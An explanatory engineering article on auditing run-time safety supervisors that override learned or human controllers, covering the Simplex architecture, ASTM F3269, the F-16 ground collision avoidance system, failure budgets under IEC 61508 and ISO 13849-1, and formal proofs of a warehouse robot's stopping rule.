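# Auditing Safety Supervisors for Tamper Resistance and Formal Verification

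## What a safety supervisor is and why regulators rely on one

A safety supervisor is a small, separate part of a machine or software system that monitors a more complex controller and overrides it when the system is about to cross a safety limit. One such device on a fighter aircraft takes the controls from an unconscious pilot and pulls up before the aircraft hits the ground. Engineers have built similar supervisors into road vehicles, walking robots, spacecraft and manipulator arms. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) saw them becoming the dominant way to enforce safety in real autonomous systems. This practice, called run-time assurance, keeps a system safe by monitoring and overriding an unproven component during operation instead of proving it correct beforehand.

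The unproven component can be a person or ordinary software too complicated to check, but increasingly it is a learned controller, whose behaviour comes from training on data. A supervisor changes what the manufacturer has to prove, without improving the controller itself. Instead of showing that the controller never does anything dangerous, the manufacturer must show that a much smaller program detects the danger in time and that a simple, trusted action, called the fallback, then keeps people safe. Regulators have good reason to accept this substitute, because nobody can yet produce the original proof for most learned controllers.

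### Why a learned controller is hard to certify

Conventional approval of critical software depends on tracing code and tests back to written requirements. Engineers write the requirements, refine them into a specification exact enough to test against, and record which requirement each piece of code serves. Testers derive their cases from the requirements and measure how much of the code those cases exercise. For the most critical airborne software, the guideline DO-178C calls for tests that drive every decision in the code, and every condition inside a decision, to each possible outcome. Measuring coverage also exposes code that no requirement accounts for and that might do something unintended. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020), a slide presentation for the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, describes assurance as showing both that things work and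 that there are no surprises.

Neural networks often lack the requirements that this process starts from. In *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, Goodloe, of NASA's Langley Research Center, points out that engineers often turn to machine learning precisely where they cannot write a specification. Many gigabytes of bird photographs, for example, do not define a hummingbird. Without a definition, there is no requirement to trace and no dependable way to judge whether a test answer is right. Code coverage is also uninformative, because a network's behaviour depends on its trained numbers, while the program that runs it is mostly repeated multiplications and additions. A few inputs will exercise nearly all of that code, whether the network is excellent or dangerous. Some researchers count activated neurons instead of lines of code, but Goodloe considers full coverage by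 that measure easy to achieve and not very meaningful.

Larger models have not eased the problem. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) find in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that engineers face severe problems of scale and specification when they apply formal proof directly to such models, and that a strong benchmark score does not establish that the machine containing the model behaves correctly. In aviation, the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE were still developing their joint process standard for learned components in November 2026, according to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical engineering.

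Goodloe also suggests that a designer who cannot specify the learned component can sometimes specify safe operation of the system around it. Nobody can define a good route through a busy warehouse for every case, but the rule "do not drive into anything" is easy to write, and a small program can check it once someone adds distances and speeds. The method only works for properties that a program can check while the system runs. A program can check during flight that an aircraft has stayed inside a boundary on a map, but not that an image classifier was right to call something a Persian cat.

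### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers call the basic design the Simplex architecture. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the name to a 1998 paper by Seto, Sha and others, and the motto "using simplicity to control complexity" to a 2001 article by the computer scientist Lui Sha.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, gives the example of two sorting programs, a slow one that has been formally proved correct and a fast one that nobody has managed to prove correct. The two run in separate virtual machines, and the fast program can rearrange the items on the list but not add, alter or delete any. If the fast program finishes before a timer runs out and a simple check confirms the order, its result is used. Otherwise, the slow program does the sorting. The output is correct whatever the fast program does,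 even if another program or a person takes its place.

Moving machines need one change to this scheme, because often nobody can tell whether a steering command is correct, only where it will lead. At each step, the Simplex monitor therefore predicts the state that the controller's command would produce and checks whether the fallback would still work from there. If it would, the 

command passes unaltered. Otherwise, the fallback takes over immediately, while it still works. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour, which has broken no rule but cannot brake in time. They call a state "safe" only if the machine can stay within its limits indefinitely from that state. A machine that starts in a safe state therefore remains in one, however bad its controller, as long as the mathematical model of the machine is accurate.

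A designer who underestimates the set of safe states gets an overly cautious supervisor, which intervenes too early and wastes the learned controller's abilities. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this waste on a wheeled robot following a path, with a controller trained to imitate example behaviour. Their supervisor kept the robot safe, and its decisions took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, under a tenth of the control period. Path tracking is a narrower task than avoiding people, but the result shows that the checking can be fast enough for a small machine.

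According to Sha, verifying any such design means showing that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple component, that the simple component runs on time, and that it works correctly despite every fault the designers have assumed. These requirements cover accidents, but not deliberate attempts to disable or bypass the simple component.

### The parts of a supervisor in ASTM F3269-21

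The international standards organisation ASTM turned the pattern into requirements, chiefly for unmanned aircraft, in its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021). The standard's architecture has five parts.

The vehicle nearly always follows commands from the unproven function, which ASTM calls the "complex function". This function can be anything that lacks accepted design assurance, including a commercial product whose source code is unavailable.

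Sensor data reach the supervisor through an input manager. The input manager discards or flags impossible values, such as a compass heading above 360 degrees, and uses known models of behaviour to compare independent measurements. Without these checks, a broken sensor could cause even a correctly designed monitor to produce the wrong result.

The safety monitor uses the checked data to evaluate continuously whether the vehicle is heading out of bounds. It works with an outer and an inner limit. If the vehicle crosses the outer limit, the supervisor has failed. The inner limit, or trigger threshold, must be far enough inside the outer one to leave time for sensing, deciding, switching and recovering, and ASTM requires the designer to quantify those delays. When the vehicle crosses the inner limit, the monitor selects a fallback and signals the switch. Only the monitor controls the switch,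 which passes on commands from exactly one source at a time. The fallback must have its output ready the moment it is selected and must keep the vehicle inside the outer limit.

A supervisor of this kind protects the vehicle only in conditions where a monitor can detect the misbehaviour and a fallback can deal with it. ASTM requires the designer to identify those conditions and keep the system within them. A supervisor leaves less to prove, but Nagarajan and colleagues add that its parts need the same level of assurance that the unproven function would have needed.

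In return, a manufacturer can upgrade the unproven function after certification with few changes to the approval. This is very attractive commercially when the function is a network that its maker retrains every few weeks. It also tempts designers to use run-time assurance to make up for a poor complex function, which ASTM warns against. If a retrained controller errs more often, the supervisor has to intervene more often, which uses up the allowance for failures faster.

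Cofer questions whether anyone can define a monitor and a fallback that are easier to verify than the learned component. In his team's demonstration, a network trained only on morning scenes steered a taxiing aircraft from camera images at four in the afternoon. The supervisor intervened and kept the aircraft safe, but to do so it used satellite positioning, a conventional vision algorithm, inertial sensors and a program to choose among them. An auditor therefore has to check whether a supervisor is simple.

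### Ground collision avoidance in the F-16

The best-documented safety supervisor in service, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), monitors an aircraft flown by a human. In May 2016 a student F-16 pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, in another aircraft, told him three times to recover. At about the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

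Auto GCAS projects the path a recovery would take and compares it with a stored terrain map. If that path comes within a buffer of the ground, the system performs its only manoeuvre, rolling the aircraft to wings level and pulling up at five times the force of gravity. ASTM uses ground collision avoidance as its worked example and treats the pilot as the unproven function, because even a licensed pilot may be disoriented or unconscious.

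The designers' first requirement was to do no harm, their second was not to interfere with the pilot, and preventing collisions came third. Hobbs and colleagues explain this order by citing a pilot who indicated that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. The developers therefore measured when pilots would pull up, and set the system to act with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. They also gave the pilot an off switch, which helped win trust. A trained pilot whose own life is at stake may be a fit person to hold such a switch, but in a warehouse it would be the easiest way to bypass the supervisor.

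Air Combat Command, part of the US Air Force, reports 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 test flights without a failure. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots in service, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Neither count is dated, and they may differ because they were made at different times. An auditor can't calculate a failure rate from a count of rescues, because it leaves out the occasions when the system should have acted and did not.

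### What a supervisor is not

An emergency stop button may cut the same power and apply the same brakes as a supervisor, but it does nothing until a person sees the danger and presses it. A human overseer has the same weakness, as the instructor's three radio calls show. People can still have duties around a supervisor. Hobbs and colleagues mention turning it off, adjusting its sensitivity and triggering the fallback by hand, and the audit should cover all three.

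An event recorder, the "black box" of aviation, only stores what happened and cannot prevent an accident. Goodloe says that fitting one to a learning system is sound engineering practice and is useful for investigating accidents, but concludes that it does not really improve assurance.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which sets the safety duties for machines sold in the Union, uses "supervisor" to mean a person. Its "supervisory function" is the remote, intermittent surveillance of an autonomous mobile machine through a device that delivers alerts and accepts limited orders. A manufacturer who calls an automatic braking component a "supervisor" in a technical file should state that the word refers to the component, because readers may otherwise think it means a person.

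### The language of an audit

Hobbs and colleagues define assurance as justified confidence, based on evidence, that a system functions as intended. Certification is the narrower step of determining that the system meets a set of criteria for its class. An audit is an examination of the evidence by someone independent enough to reject it. Much of that evidence comes from tests, which sample a system's behaviour. Formal verification is a mathematical proof, checked by software, that a model or program has a stated property in every case that satisfies stated assumptions. The proof does not cover cases outside those assumptions.

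Tamper resistance is how difficult it is for a stated attacker to alter, disable or bypass the supervisor. The attacker must be stated because a lock that stops a curious employee may not delay a technician with the service laptop. An assurance case combines the evidence. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes such cases as structured arguments that a system satisfies explicit safety claims.

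### A warehouse robot as the example

As an example with invented figures, a robot carries shelves at up to 2 metres per second through a warehouse where people also walk. A learned planner chooses its speed and direction. The planner runs on a large onboard computer and receives new versions over the warehouse network. The supervisor runs on its own small processor. Twenty times a second, it reads the wheel speed and the distance to the nearest obstacle ahead. Technicians load its program and settings through a service port.

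The brakes slow the robot by at least 2 metres per second every second. They take hold within 0.2 seconds, including the wait for the next sensor reading, and the distance sensor may be wrong by up to 0.1 metres. At full speed the robot therefore covers up to 0.4 metres before braking begins and up to 1.0 metre while braking. The sensor error brings the total to 1.5 metres. At half speed the total is 0.55 metres. The supervisor must brake as soon as the measured distance falls to the total for the current speed.

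| Part | F-16 | Warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| Unproven function | Pilot | Learned planner |
| Input checks | Tests of navigation and other subsystems | Range and consistency checks on distance and speed |
| Safety monitor | Compares the projected recovery path with the terrain | Compares the measured distance with the stopping distance |
| Switch | Gives control to the autopilot | Cuts off the planner's drive commands |
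| Fallback | Roll to wings level and pull up | Brake to a standstill |

An audit of this supervisor must answer three questions.

The 1.5-metre rule is enough for a stationary shelf but would let the robot hit a person walking towards it. The robot needs 1.2 seconds to stop from full speed, and in that time a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers another 1.9 metres.

The program may not follow the rule, for example because a programmer confused millimetres with centimetres or let the robot keep driving when the sensor returns no reading.

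A safety supervisor could be bypassed even if its rule is correct and its program implements that rule faithfully. For example, a shift manager tired of needless stops could have a technician load a shorter stopping distance through the service port. The robot on the warehouse floor would then be running something different from what the manufacturer has on file.

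## Setting out what the audit must establish

An auditor cannot judge the robot's braking rule, its program or its protection against the shift manager until the manufacturer has written down exactly what the supervisor must achieve. Each requirement must be specific enough that a test could show it has not been met. For example, a single collision in the stated conditions would disprove "From any speed up to 2 metres per second, on a dry and level floor, the robot stops before it touches a stationary obstacle ahead". "The supervisor keeps the robot safe" is too vague for any test result to contradict.

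Evidence has to meet a similar standard. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) defines evidence as the products of development work together with statements of fact that someone can verify. By that definition, test logs become evidence only when the manufacturer adds the claim they support.

### From hazards to claims

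Hazard analysis starts with the ways the machine could hurt someone. The warehouse robot could drive into a person, swing a shelf into a bystander while turning, drop its load, or roll down a ramp after stopping. Its supervisor measures only the distance ahead, so it can prevent only the first, and only while the robot drives forward. The manufacturer must deal with the rest by other means, such as a drive that cannot reverse or a lower speed in turns. The auditor should look for hazards that no safeguard covers.

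The manufacturer then specifies a safety function for each hazard that the controls must handle. ISO 13849-1 is the main international standard for this work on machines. According to *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a summary by the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), the specification must include the triggering event, the reaction, the permitted response time, the operating modes, the behaviour when power fails, the expected rate of demands and the conditions for restarting.

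*Funktionale Sicherheit von Maschinensteuerungen* (Hauke, Bömer and colleagues, 2025) works through the example of a machine that cuts stacks of paper. The operator must hold down two buttons during a cut. Releasing either one interrupts the cut, and springs return the blade and clamp to the top. The permitted response time is 250 milliseconds, which suits the distance between the buttons and the blade. If a later model had its buttons closer to the blade, 250 milliseconds might be too long.

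The robot's specification might look like this:

| Item | Claim | Assumption that could be false |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | The moving robot never touches an obstacle ahead | Obstacles stand still |
| Trigger | The supervisor brakes when the measured distance falls to the stopping distance | The sensor is wrong by at most 0.1 metres, even for dark clothing |
| Reaction time | The brakes take hold within 0.2 seconds | The processor never skips a reading |
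| Fallback | The robot slows by at least 2 metres per second every second | The floor is dry and level, the brakes are sound and the load is within its limit |
| Response time | The robot stands still within 1.2 seconds | The robot never exceeds 2 metres per second |
| Restart | The robot moves again only after the path is clear and a person has pressed reset | Nobody can tape the reset button down |

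The auditor can reject the first row without running a test, because people walk in this warehouse. The fifth row prevents a common confusion about response time. A manufacturer might quote 0.2 seconds, but under ISO 13849-1 the response time runs until the machine reaches its safe state, which takes six times as long. The standard also requires the controls to detect a change in the reset signal, so a button taped down permanently does not restart the machine.

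Some assumptions are true when a machine is delivered but become false later. Hauke and colleagues expect the paper cutter to run for about 20 years, during which wear may lengthen its stopping time, so they require the machine to detect an overrun and shut down. The robot needs an equivalent check that measures its deceleration at each stop and prevents it from driving once that deceleration falls below 2 m/s².

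Operating conditions need the same treatment. Nagarajan and colleagues propose checking the unproven component's whole intended range point by point to find the conditions that a supervisor cannot handle. The designer must then close each gap or prohibit operation there. A wet loading bay is such a gap for the robot because its brakes grip less well there. The manufacturer needs something that keeps the robot out of the bay or slows it down there, because an instruction in the manual would have no effect on the planner.

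### Targets per demand and per hour

No supervisor works every time, so the claims need an integrity target, which is the highest rate or probability of dangerous failure allowed for the supervisor. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, groups such targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs), while ISO 13849-1 uses five performance levels, from a (the weakest) to e. *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) gives the SIL bands for the process industry's version of IEC 61508. The table adds the corresponding performance levels.

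| Level | Failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour | ISO 13849-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | b and c |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | d |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | e |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | none |

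Engineers state the target per demand when demands come at most once a year. A fault may then go unnoticed for months, so the target limits the chance that the supervisor is out of order when it is needed. When demands are more frequent, the next one soon exposes any fault. The rate of new faults is then close to the rate of accidents, so engineers state the target per hour. ISO 13849-1 covers only functions with more than one demand a year, so its levels are always per hour.

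Where no product standard fixes the level for a type of machine, ISO 13849-1 offers three questions for choosing it: whether the injury could be permanent or fatal, whether people are exposed often (as a guide, more than once every 15 minutes) or for long periods, and whether they can get out of the way. A loaded robot can kill, people cross its path all day, and Hauke and colleagues treat anything faster than 1 metre per second as too fast to escape. These answers put the robot at level e. A designer may go down one level after documenting why a hazardous event is unlikely, but cannot make that case for a planner that issues dozens of unsafe commands a year.

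### The failure budget for the robot

Suppose the planner issues 0.01 unsafe commands an hour, about 88 in a year of continuous running, and the regulator tolerates one dangerous event per million hours. A dangerous event here is an unsafe command that the supervisor fails to stop, whether or not anyone is hurt. Following the formula that Lundteigen and colleagues use, the permitted share of misses is the target divided by the demand rate:

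0.000001 per hour ÷ 0.01 per hour = 0.0001

The supervisor may therefore miss at most 1 demand in 10,000. If a retrained planner issues twice as many unsafe commands, the limit tightens to 1 in 20,000, even though the supervisor has not changed. The demand rate is an assumption, so the manufacturer has to keep measuring it after approval.

The same target can also have two different labels. It is at the upper edge of SIL 2 in the hourly column when expressed as one event per million hours, but on the border between SIL 3 and SIL 4 in the demand column when expressed as 1 miss in 10,000 demands. Lundteigen and colleagues note that the process-industry standard allows either measure when demands are frequent and gives no guidance on choosing between them. An auditor should ask for the number and its unit, and treat the label as secondary.

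The calculation so far covers misses on individual demands. A working sensor may miss a person in black clothing at an awkward angle and then detect the next person. But if a hardware fault, such as a relay welding shut, leaves the motor connected, the supervisor fails at every demand until someone repairs it. The first demand after the fault comes 100 hours later on average, so nearly every undetected fault of this kind leads to a dangerous event. The manufacturer must add the rate of these faults directly to the budget, without multiplying it by the demand rate.

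At level e, hardware faults may use up to a tenth of the robot's allowance, which tightens the limit on misses to about 1 in 11,000. At level d, hardware faults could use the whole allowance. A certificate for level e does not cover the person in black clothing, because the calculation behind it counts only component failures. The hourly figure also excludes mistakes in the program, which Hauke and colleagues class as systematic failures. These are present from the start, and manufacturers control them through how they develop and check the design.

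Self-tests help only if they find a fault before the next demand occurs. With annual inspections, 88 demands would occur between tests. Under ISO 13849-1, a single-channel design that relies on testing must test at least 100 times as often as demands occur, or test at the moment of the demand and still prevent the harm. For the robot, the first option means a test every hour. A fault then lasts half an hour on average before a test reveals it, and the chance of a demand in that half hour is 0.5%.

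Only an automatic test can run that often. Lundteigen and colleagues calculate that a gas-flaring system with 20 demands a year and a strict target would need 359 manual tests a year, which they call unrealistic, partly because the tests would wear out the equipment. They suggest also counting successful responses to real demands as tests. In their illustrative failure rates, the valve accounts for nearly three quarters of dangerous failures and the logic unit for about 2%. The robot's brakes and relays likewise deserve at least as much of an auditor's time as its processor, and the failure calculation must cover every component from the sensor to the wheels.

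All these figures rest on the assumption that the supervisor's failures have nothing to do with the planner's. Suppose instead that both use the same distance sensor, and that 1% of unsafe commands arise because the sensor reports a clear path when a person is standing there. The planner drives on for exactly the reason that the supervisor does not brake. The rate of dangerous events from this cause alone is:

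0.01 per hour × 0.01 = 0.0001 per hour

That is one event in 10,000 hours, 100 times the target rate, even if the supervisor stops every other unsafe command. A fleet of 100 robots running day and night would have a dangerous event about every four days, while the target allows one every 14 months. A better processor or a more careful program would not lower this rate. To meet the target, the manufacturer must bring the shared fraction of unsafe commands below 1 in 10,000. One robot would need more than a century to issue 10,000 unsafe commands, so operating records from a few machines cannot show that the fraction is this low, and the manufacturer must argue it from the design.

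### What the auditor should find in the design

Every path to the motors and brakes must pass through the supervisor. Besides the planner's drive commands, a robot may accept commands from a handheld remote control, a docking routine or a diagnostic tool on the service port. The auditor should trace the path from each source on the wiring and network diagrams, then disconnect the supervisor's permission signal and confirm that none of these sources can move the robot. The auditor should also check what can influence the supervisor. Nagarajan and colleagues want the monitor protected from corruption by unproven data, including the output of the component it watches. The robot's supervisor avoids the problem by reading nothing from the planner.

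The supervisor also needs its own sensors and power supply. ISO 13849-1 checks for failures with a shared cause, such as dirt, heat or a short circuit, by requiring a design to score at least 65 of 100 points for protective measures. Part 6 of IEC 61508 offers a method for quantifying such failures (IEC, 2010). But the ISO check covers only parallel channels within the safety controls. The planner is not one of those channels, so a supervisor could score 100 points and still share a sensor with it. The auditor has to ask about such sharing separately.

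Where a shared source of data is unavoidable, a second sensor can check it. *Certification Aspects of Runtime Assurance for Urban Air Mobility* (Torens, Nagarajan and colleagues) describes drones that avoid other aircraft using the positions those aircraft broadcast. Because a broadcast can be wrong or fake, the drone must compare it with its own active surveillance sensor every ten seconds, and the two distances must agree to within a quarter of a nautical mile. The drone may manoeuvre automatically only around aircraft that have passed this check. The second sensor should work on a different principle from the first, since dust that covers one laser scanner will probably cover another one next to it.

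If the supervisor fails, the machine must stop. The paper cutter achieves this with springs, which lift the blade without electricity. In the robot, springs should apply the brakes unless power holds them off, and the motor should run only while the supervisor keeps renewing its permission. Then a cut cable, a crashed program or a dead battery will stop the robot just as a brake command would. The auditor can test all three failures in an afternoon.

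Finally, the fallback must not create a danger of its own. When the robot brakes to a standstill, a tall shelf may topple, a following truck may hit the robot, or the robot may block a fire exit or stop with someone pinned against a rack. Hauke and colleagues consider entrapment for the paper cutter, whose springs move the blade and clamp back to free a trapped person. The robot's brakes would hold it in place, so rescuers need a way to release them by hand. The auditor should add that release to the list of paths to the wheels.

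### A limit on needless stops

A supervisor that stops the robot for a drifting plastic bag does no direct harm, but it gives staff a reason to disable it. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a survey, conducted between 2020 and 2022, of 839 people, mostly workplace safety specialists, about machines in German companies. On average, they estimated that staff had defeated the safeguards on 27.2% of machines, and on 10% permanently. The respondents were volunteers, and most of the machines were not mobile robots. Still, about 45% of respondents reported that people frequently or permanently defeat movable guards, compared with 15% for devices such as light barriers, which get in the way less.

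The robot's budget allows almost no time with the supervisor off. Every unsafe command then becomes a dangerous event, so 53 minutes uses up a whole year's allowance, and one eight-hour shift uses up nine years'. If warehouses permanently disabled the supervisor on 10% of robots, the fleet would average one dangerous event per 1,000 robot hours, a thousand times the target. A manufacturer could spend years reducing missed demands from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, and an irritated shift manager who turns the supervisor off could add far more risk than that work removed.

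ISO 13849-1 now requires designers to minimise the motives for defeating a safety function, but nobody can audit that duty until it is expressed as a number. How many needless stops people will accept depends on the workplace, so the manufacturer should measure it in a trial, much as the developers of the F-16 system measured when pilots would pull up. The trial should record the stops, the time lost and every request to override the supervisor.

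Suppose it shows that staff accept one needless stop per robot in an eight-hour shift. The supervisor takes 576,000 readings per shift, so at most 1 reading in 576,000 may trigger a false stop. Even then, staff would see about a dozen needless stops for every justified one. Requiring two successive readings before braking would filter out momentary glitches, but it would delay braking by 0.05 seconds, during which a robot at full speed travels 0.1 metres. The supervisor would have to brake that much earlier, which might cause new needless stops.

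The regulator should therefore set both limits and apply them to the same version of the supervisor with the same settings. Otherwise, it would be easy to meet the limit on missed demands by never letting the robot move, or the limit on needless stops by disconnecting the supervisor.

Ordinary work also gives people motives to defeat safeguards. In DGUV's survey, 63% of respondents named troubleshooting and clearing faults among the tasks for which people most often do so. If a robot is stuck with its front against a rack, its supervisor blocks forward motion, and someone has to free it. A slow mode with its own, shorter stopping distance would remove the temptation to bypass the supervisor. Because selecting that mode changes the protection, ISO 13849-1 treats the selector as a safety function in its own right.

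### What the applicant must hand over

Each document should support a named claim, and the auditor should treat a claim without a document as unproven. The auditor should also check the order of the documents' dates. ISO 13849-1 requires the manufacturer to review the specification before design begins, and a specification written afterwards may only describe what the supervisor already does.

| Claim | Document |
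|---|---|
| A safeguard covers every hazard | Hazard analysis, with the safeguard and required level for each hazard |
| The supervisor's task is complete and testable | Safety requirements specification, with a dated record of its review |
| The robot stays where the supervisor can protect it | Description of the operating conditions and of the means that enforce them |
| The braking rule prevents contact | Derivation or proof of the rule, with measurements of the brakes, sensor error and delays |
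| The program follows the rule | Source code, with proofs or test records for the exact version in use |
| The supervisor misses at most 1 demand in 10,000 | Records of unsafe commands and of the supervisor's responses, with the method of counting |
| Hardware faults stay within level e | Failure calculation from sensor to brakes, including the self-tests |
| Planner and supervisor share no cause of failure | Shared-cause analysis, with sensor and power diagrams |
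| No command reaches the wheels around the supervisor | Diagram of every path to the motors and brakes, with disconnection tests |
| Loss of the supervisor stops the robot | Records of tests with cut power, cut cables and a halted processor |
| Stopping is itself safe | Braking tests with full loads, and procedures for rescue and restart |
| Staff have little reason to disable the supervisor | Results of the workplace trial, and the limit on needless stops |
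| Nobody can easily alter or bypass the supervisor | Description of the expected attackers, the protection against each and everyone with access to the settings |
| Later changes do not undo the approval | Functional safety plan, naming who may change what and which checks they must repeat |

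## Proving that the supervisor's rule keeps the machine safe

A manufacturer can test the braking rule at hundreds of combinations of speed and distance, but eventually the planner will produce one that nobody tried. A proof covers every combination, whichever version of the planner is running. But it applies to a mathematical model of the robot, and the real robot may behave differently.

### The invariant

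Most such proofs use an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and stays true whatever the system does next. For a supervisor, the invariant is that the fallback would still work from the current state. For the warehouse robot, this means the obstacle is farther away than the robot's braking distance.

Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, sets out what a prover must show about an invariant. For the robot, the invariant is that every obstacle is farther away than the robot's braking distance. It must be true at the start, as it is when the robot is standing still some way from a shelf, because its braking distance is then zero. The invariant must also imply the safety claim that the robot isn't touching an obstacle. It does, because a braking distance is never negative, so any obstacle farther away than that can't be touching the robot.

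The hard part is showing that every round of checking and moving preserves the invariant, which means any number of rounds will too. While the robot brakes, each metre it travels shortens both the distance to the obstacle and the remaining braking distance by a metre, so the obstacle stays farther away than the robot needs to stop. While the planner drives, the rule must leave enough room to stop even if the planner does the worst it can before the next check.

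*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) gives this proof for wheeled robots. In the model, the controller may steer along any curve and accelerate whenever the rule allows it, and the proof must cover every possible sequence of choices. The obstacle considered at each step is arbitrary, so the result holds for the nearest one.

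### Deriving the stopping distance

Let d be the distance to the obstacle, v the robot's speed, a its greatest acceleration and b the deceleration its brakes guarantee. T is the time between checks, including any delays in the sensors, processor and brakes. In the worst case, the planner makes the robot accelerate as hard as it can for all of T.

During that time the robot travels Tv + aT²/2 and reaches a speed of v + aT. It then brakes to a standstill in (v + aT)/b seconds, at half that speed on average, and so covers another (v + aT)²/(2b). Multiplying out the square gives v²/(2b) + (a/b)(aT²/2 + Tv). Adding the distance travelled before braking gives the rule:

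d ≥ v²/(2b) + (a/b + 1)(aT²/2 + Tv)

The planner may keep driving only while this inequality is true. Mitsch and colleagues use ">" instead of "≥" so that the robot stops before it touches the obstacle.

A small delivery robot with weaker brakes than the warehouse robot travels at 1.5 m/s, accelerates at up to 0.5 m/s², brakes at 1 m/s² and has a T of 0.1 seconds. Braking from its current speed takes 1.125 metres and the second term adds 0.229 metres, so the supervisor must brake at 1.35 metres.

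Suppose the brakes deliver only 0.7 m/s², perhaps because the floor is dusty, so the robot needs 1.87 metres. If it passes the check at 1.35 metres and the planner then accelerates, it hits the obstacle at about 0.85 m/s, more than half its original speed. The proof is still valid, but it covers only values of b that the brakes can deliver, and someone entered a higher one.

The derivation also exposes a mistake in the warehouse robot's rule. At half speed, its supervisor brakes at 0.55 metres, which is enough only if the robot's speed stays constant until the brakes take hold. If the planner can accelerate at 0.5 m/s² during those 0.2 seconds, the robot needs 0.61 metres to stop, including the sensor error, and could hit a shelf at 0.5 m/s. The 1.5 metres for full speed are correct because the robot cannot go any faster. A manufacturer who tested only at full speed would therefore have missed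 the mistake.

People and vehicles move, so the rule must also allow for the distance they cover before the robot has stopped. A person walks 1.9 metres while the warehouse robot stops from full speed, which brings the total to 3.4 metres. Mitsch and colleagues call the resulting guarantee passive safety, meaning that the robot never touches anything while it is moving, although a person may still walk into it once it has stopped. They also prove a stronger property, passive friendly safety, in which the robot leaves a moving obstacle such as a forklift enough room to react and brake.

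These stronger guarantees slow the robot down. Mitsch and colleagues calculate speed limits for a robot that accelerates and brakes at 1 m/s² and reacts within 0.05 seconds. With 1.25 metres of clearance in a corridor, it may drive at 1.48 m/s if all obstacles stand still, but only at 0.77 m/s if they may move at 1 m/s. In a doorway with 0.25 metres of clearance, the same change lowers the limit from 0.61 to 0.12 m/s. A regulator who requires "a proof of safety" without naming the property will probably get a proof of the property that slows the robot least.

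### Choosing a proof method

Engineers can establish an invariant in several ways, which suit different machines.

| Method | What it needs | What it guarantees | What limits its size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem proving for hybrid systems | Equations of motion, the rule and usually an invariant found by an expert | Safety for all time and for every permitted value of the parameters | Expert time and difficult arithmetic |
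| Reachability analysis | Equations of motion, a range of starting states and bounds on the inputs | No unsafe state within a fixed period | Computing time, and errors that grow with the period |
| Barrier functions | A function that scores every state, and a check of its conditions | Safety for all time, if the conditions hold everywhere | The check, especially if the function is a neural network |
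| Model checking and shields | A finite list of states and of the moves between them | The rule holds in every listed state | The number of states, which multiplies with each added part |

KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for hybrid systems, which combine the steps of a program with continuous physical motion. Its user writes a claim of the form "if P is true at the start, Q is true after every run of the system", and the tool breaks the claim into smaller ones until only arithmetic remains. A computer can in principle settle any question in this arithmetic, but the time it takes can grow very rapidly as the formulas become more complicated. For the ground robots, Mitsch and colleagues used an earlier version of the tool, which completed 85% of the proof steps automatically. They supplied the invariants themselves.

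A prover can have bugs too. According to Platzer, the part of KeYmaera X that could accept a false proof is under 2,000 lines long, which is short enough for an outsider to review. However, KeYmaera X passes the arithmetic to an outside program, Mathematica or Z3. These programs belong to the trusted base, which is everything the proof does not cover but that must be correct for the proof to hold in the real system.

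Reachability analysis computes a region that contains every state the machine could reach within a given time. *A Verification Framework for Certifying Learning-Based Safety-Critical Aviation Systems* (Baheri, Ren and colleagues, 2022) proposes it for monitoring drones, typically 5 to 20 seconds ahead. The calculation is too slow to run in flight, so they prepare tables beforehand that give the possible change of position for each range of speed and acceleration. In flight, the monitor looks up an entry and adds the current position. A horizon of a few seconds would be enough for the warehouse robot, which stops in 1.2 seconds and then stays still. But Baheri and colleagues leave out intruders that nobody can control or predict, which would include a pedestrian in the warehouse.

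A barrier function gives each state a number that is zero or more in the permitted starting states and negative in unsafe ones. The limit on how fast this number may fall tightens as it approaches zero, and at zero it may not fall at all. A machine that starts in a permitted state and stays within this limit can therefore never reach an unsafe one. For the robot, the distance to the obstacle minus the braking distance is such a function, since braking keeps it constant. The limit applies at every instant, so a supervisor that checks 20 times a second needs an extra margin for the time between checks, as the stopping rule does.

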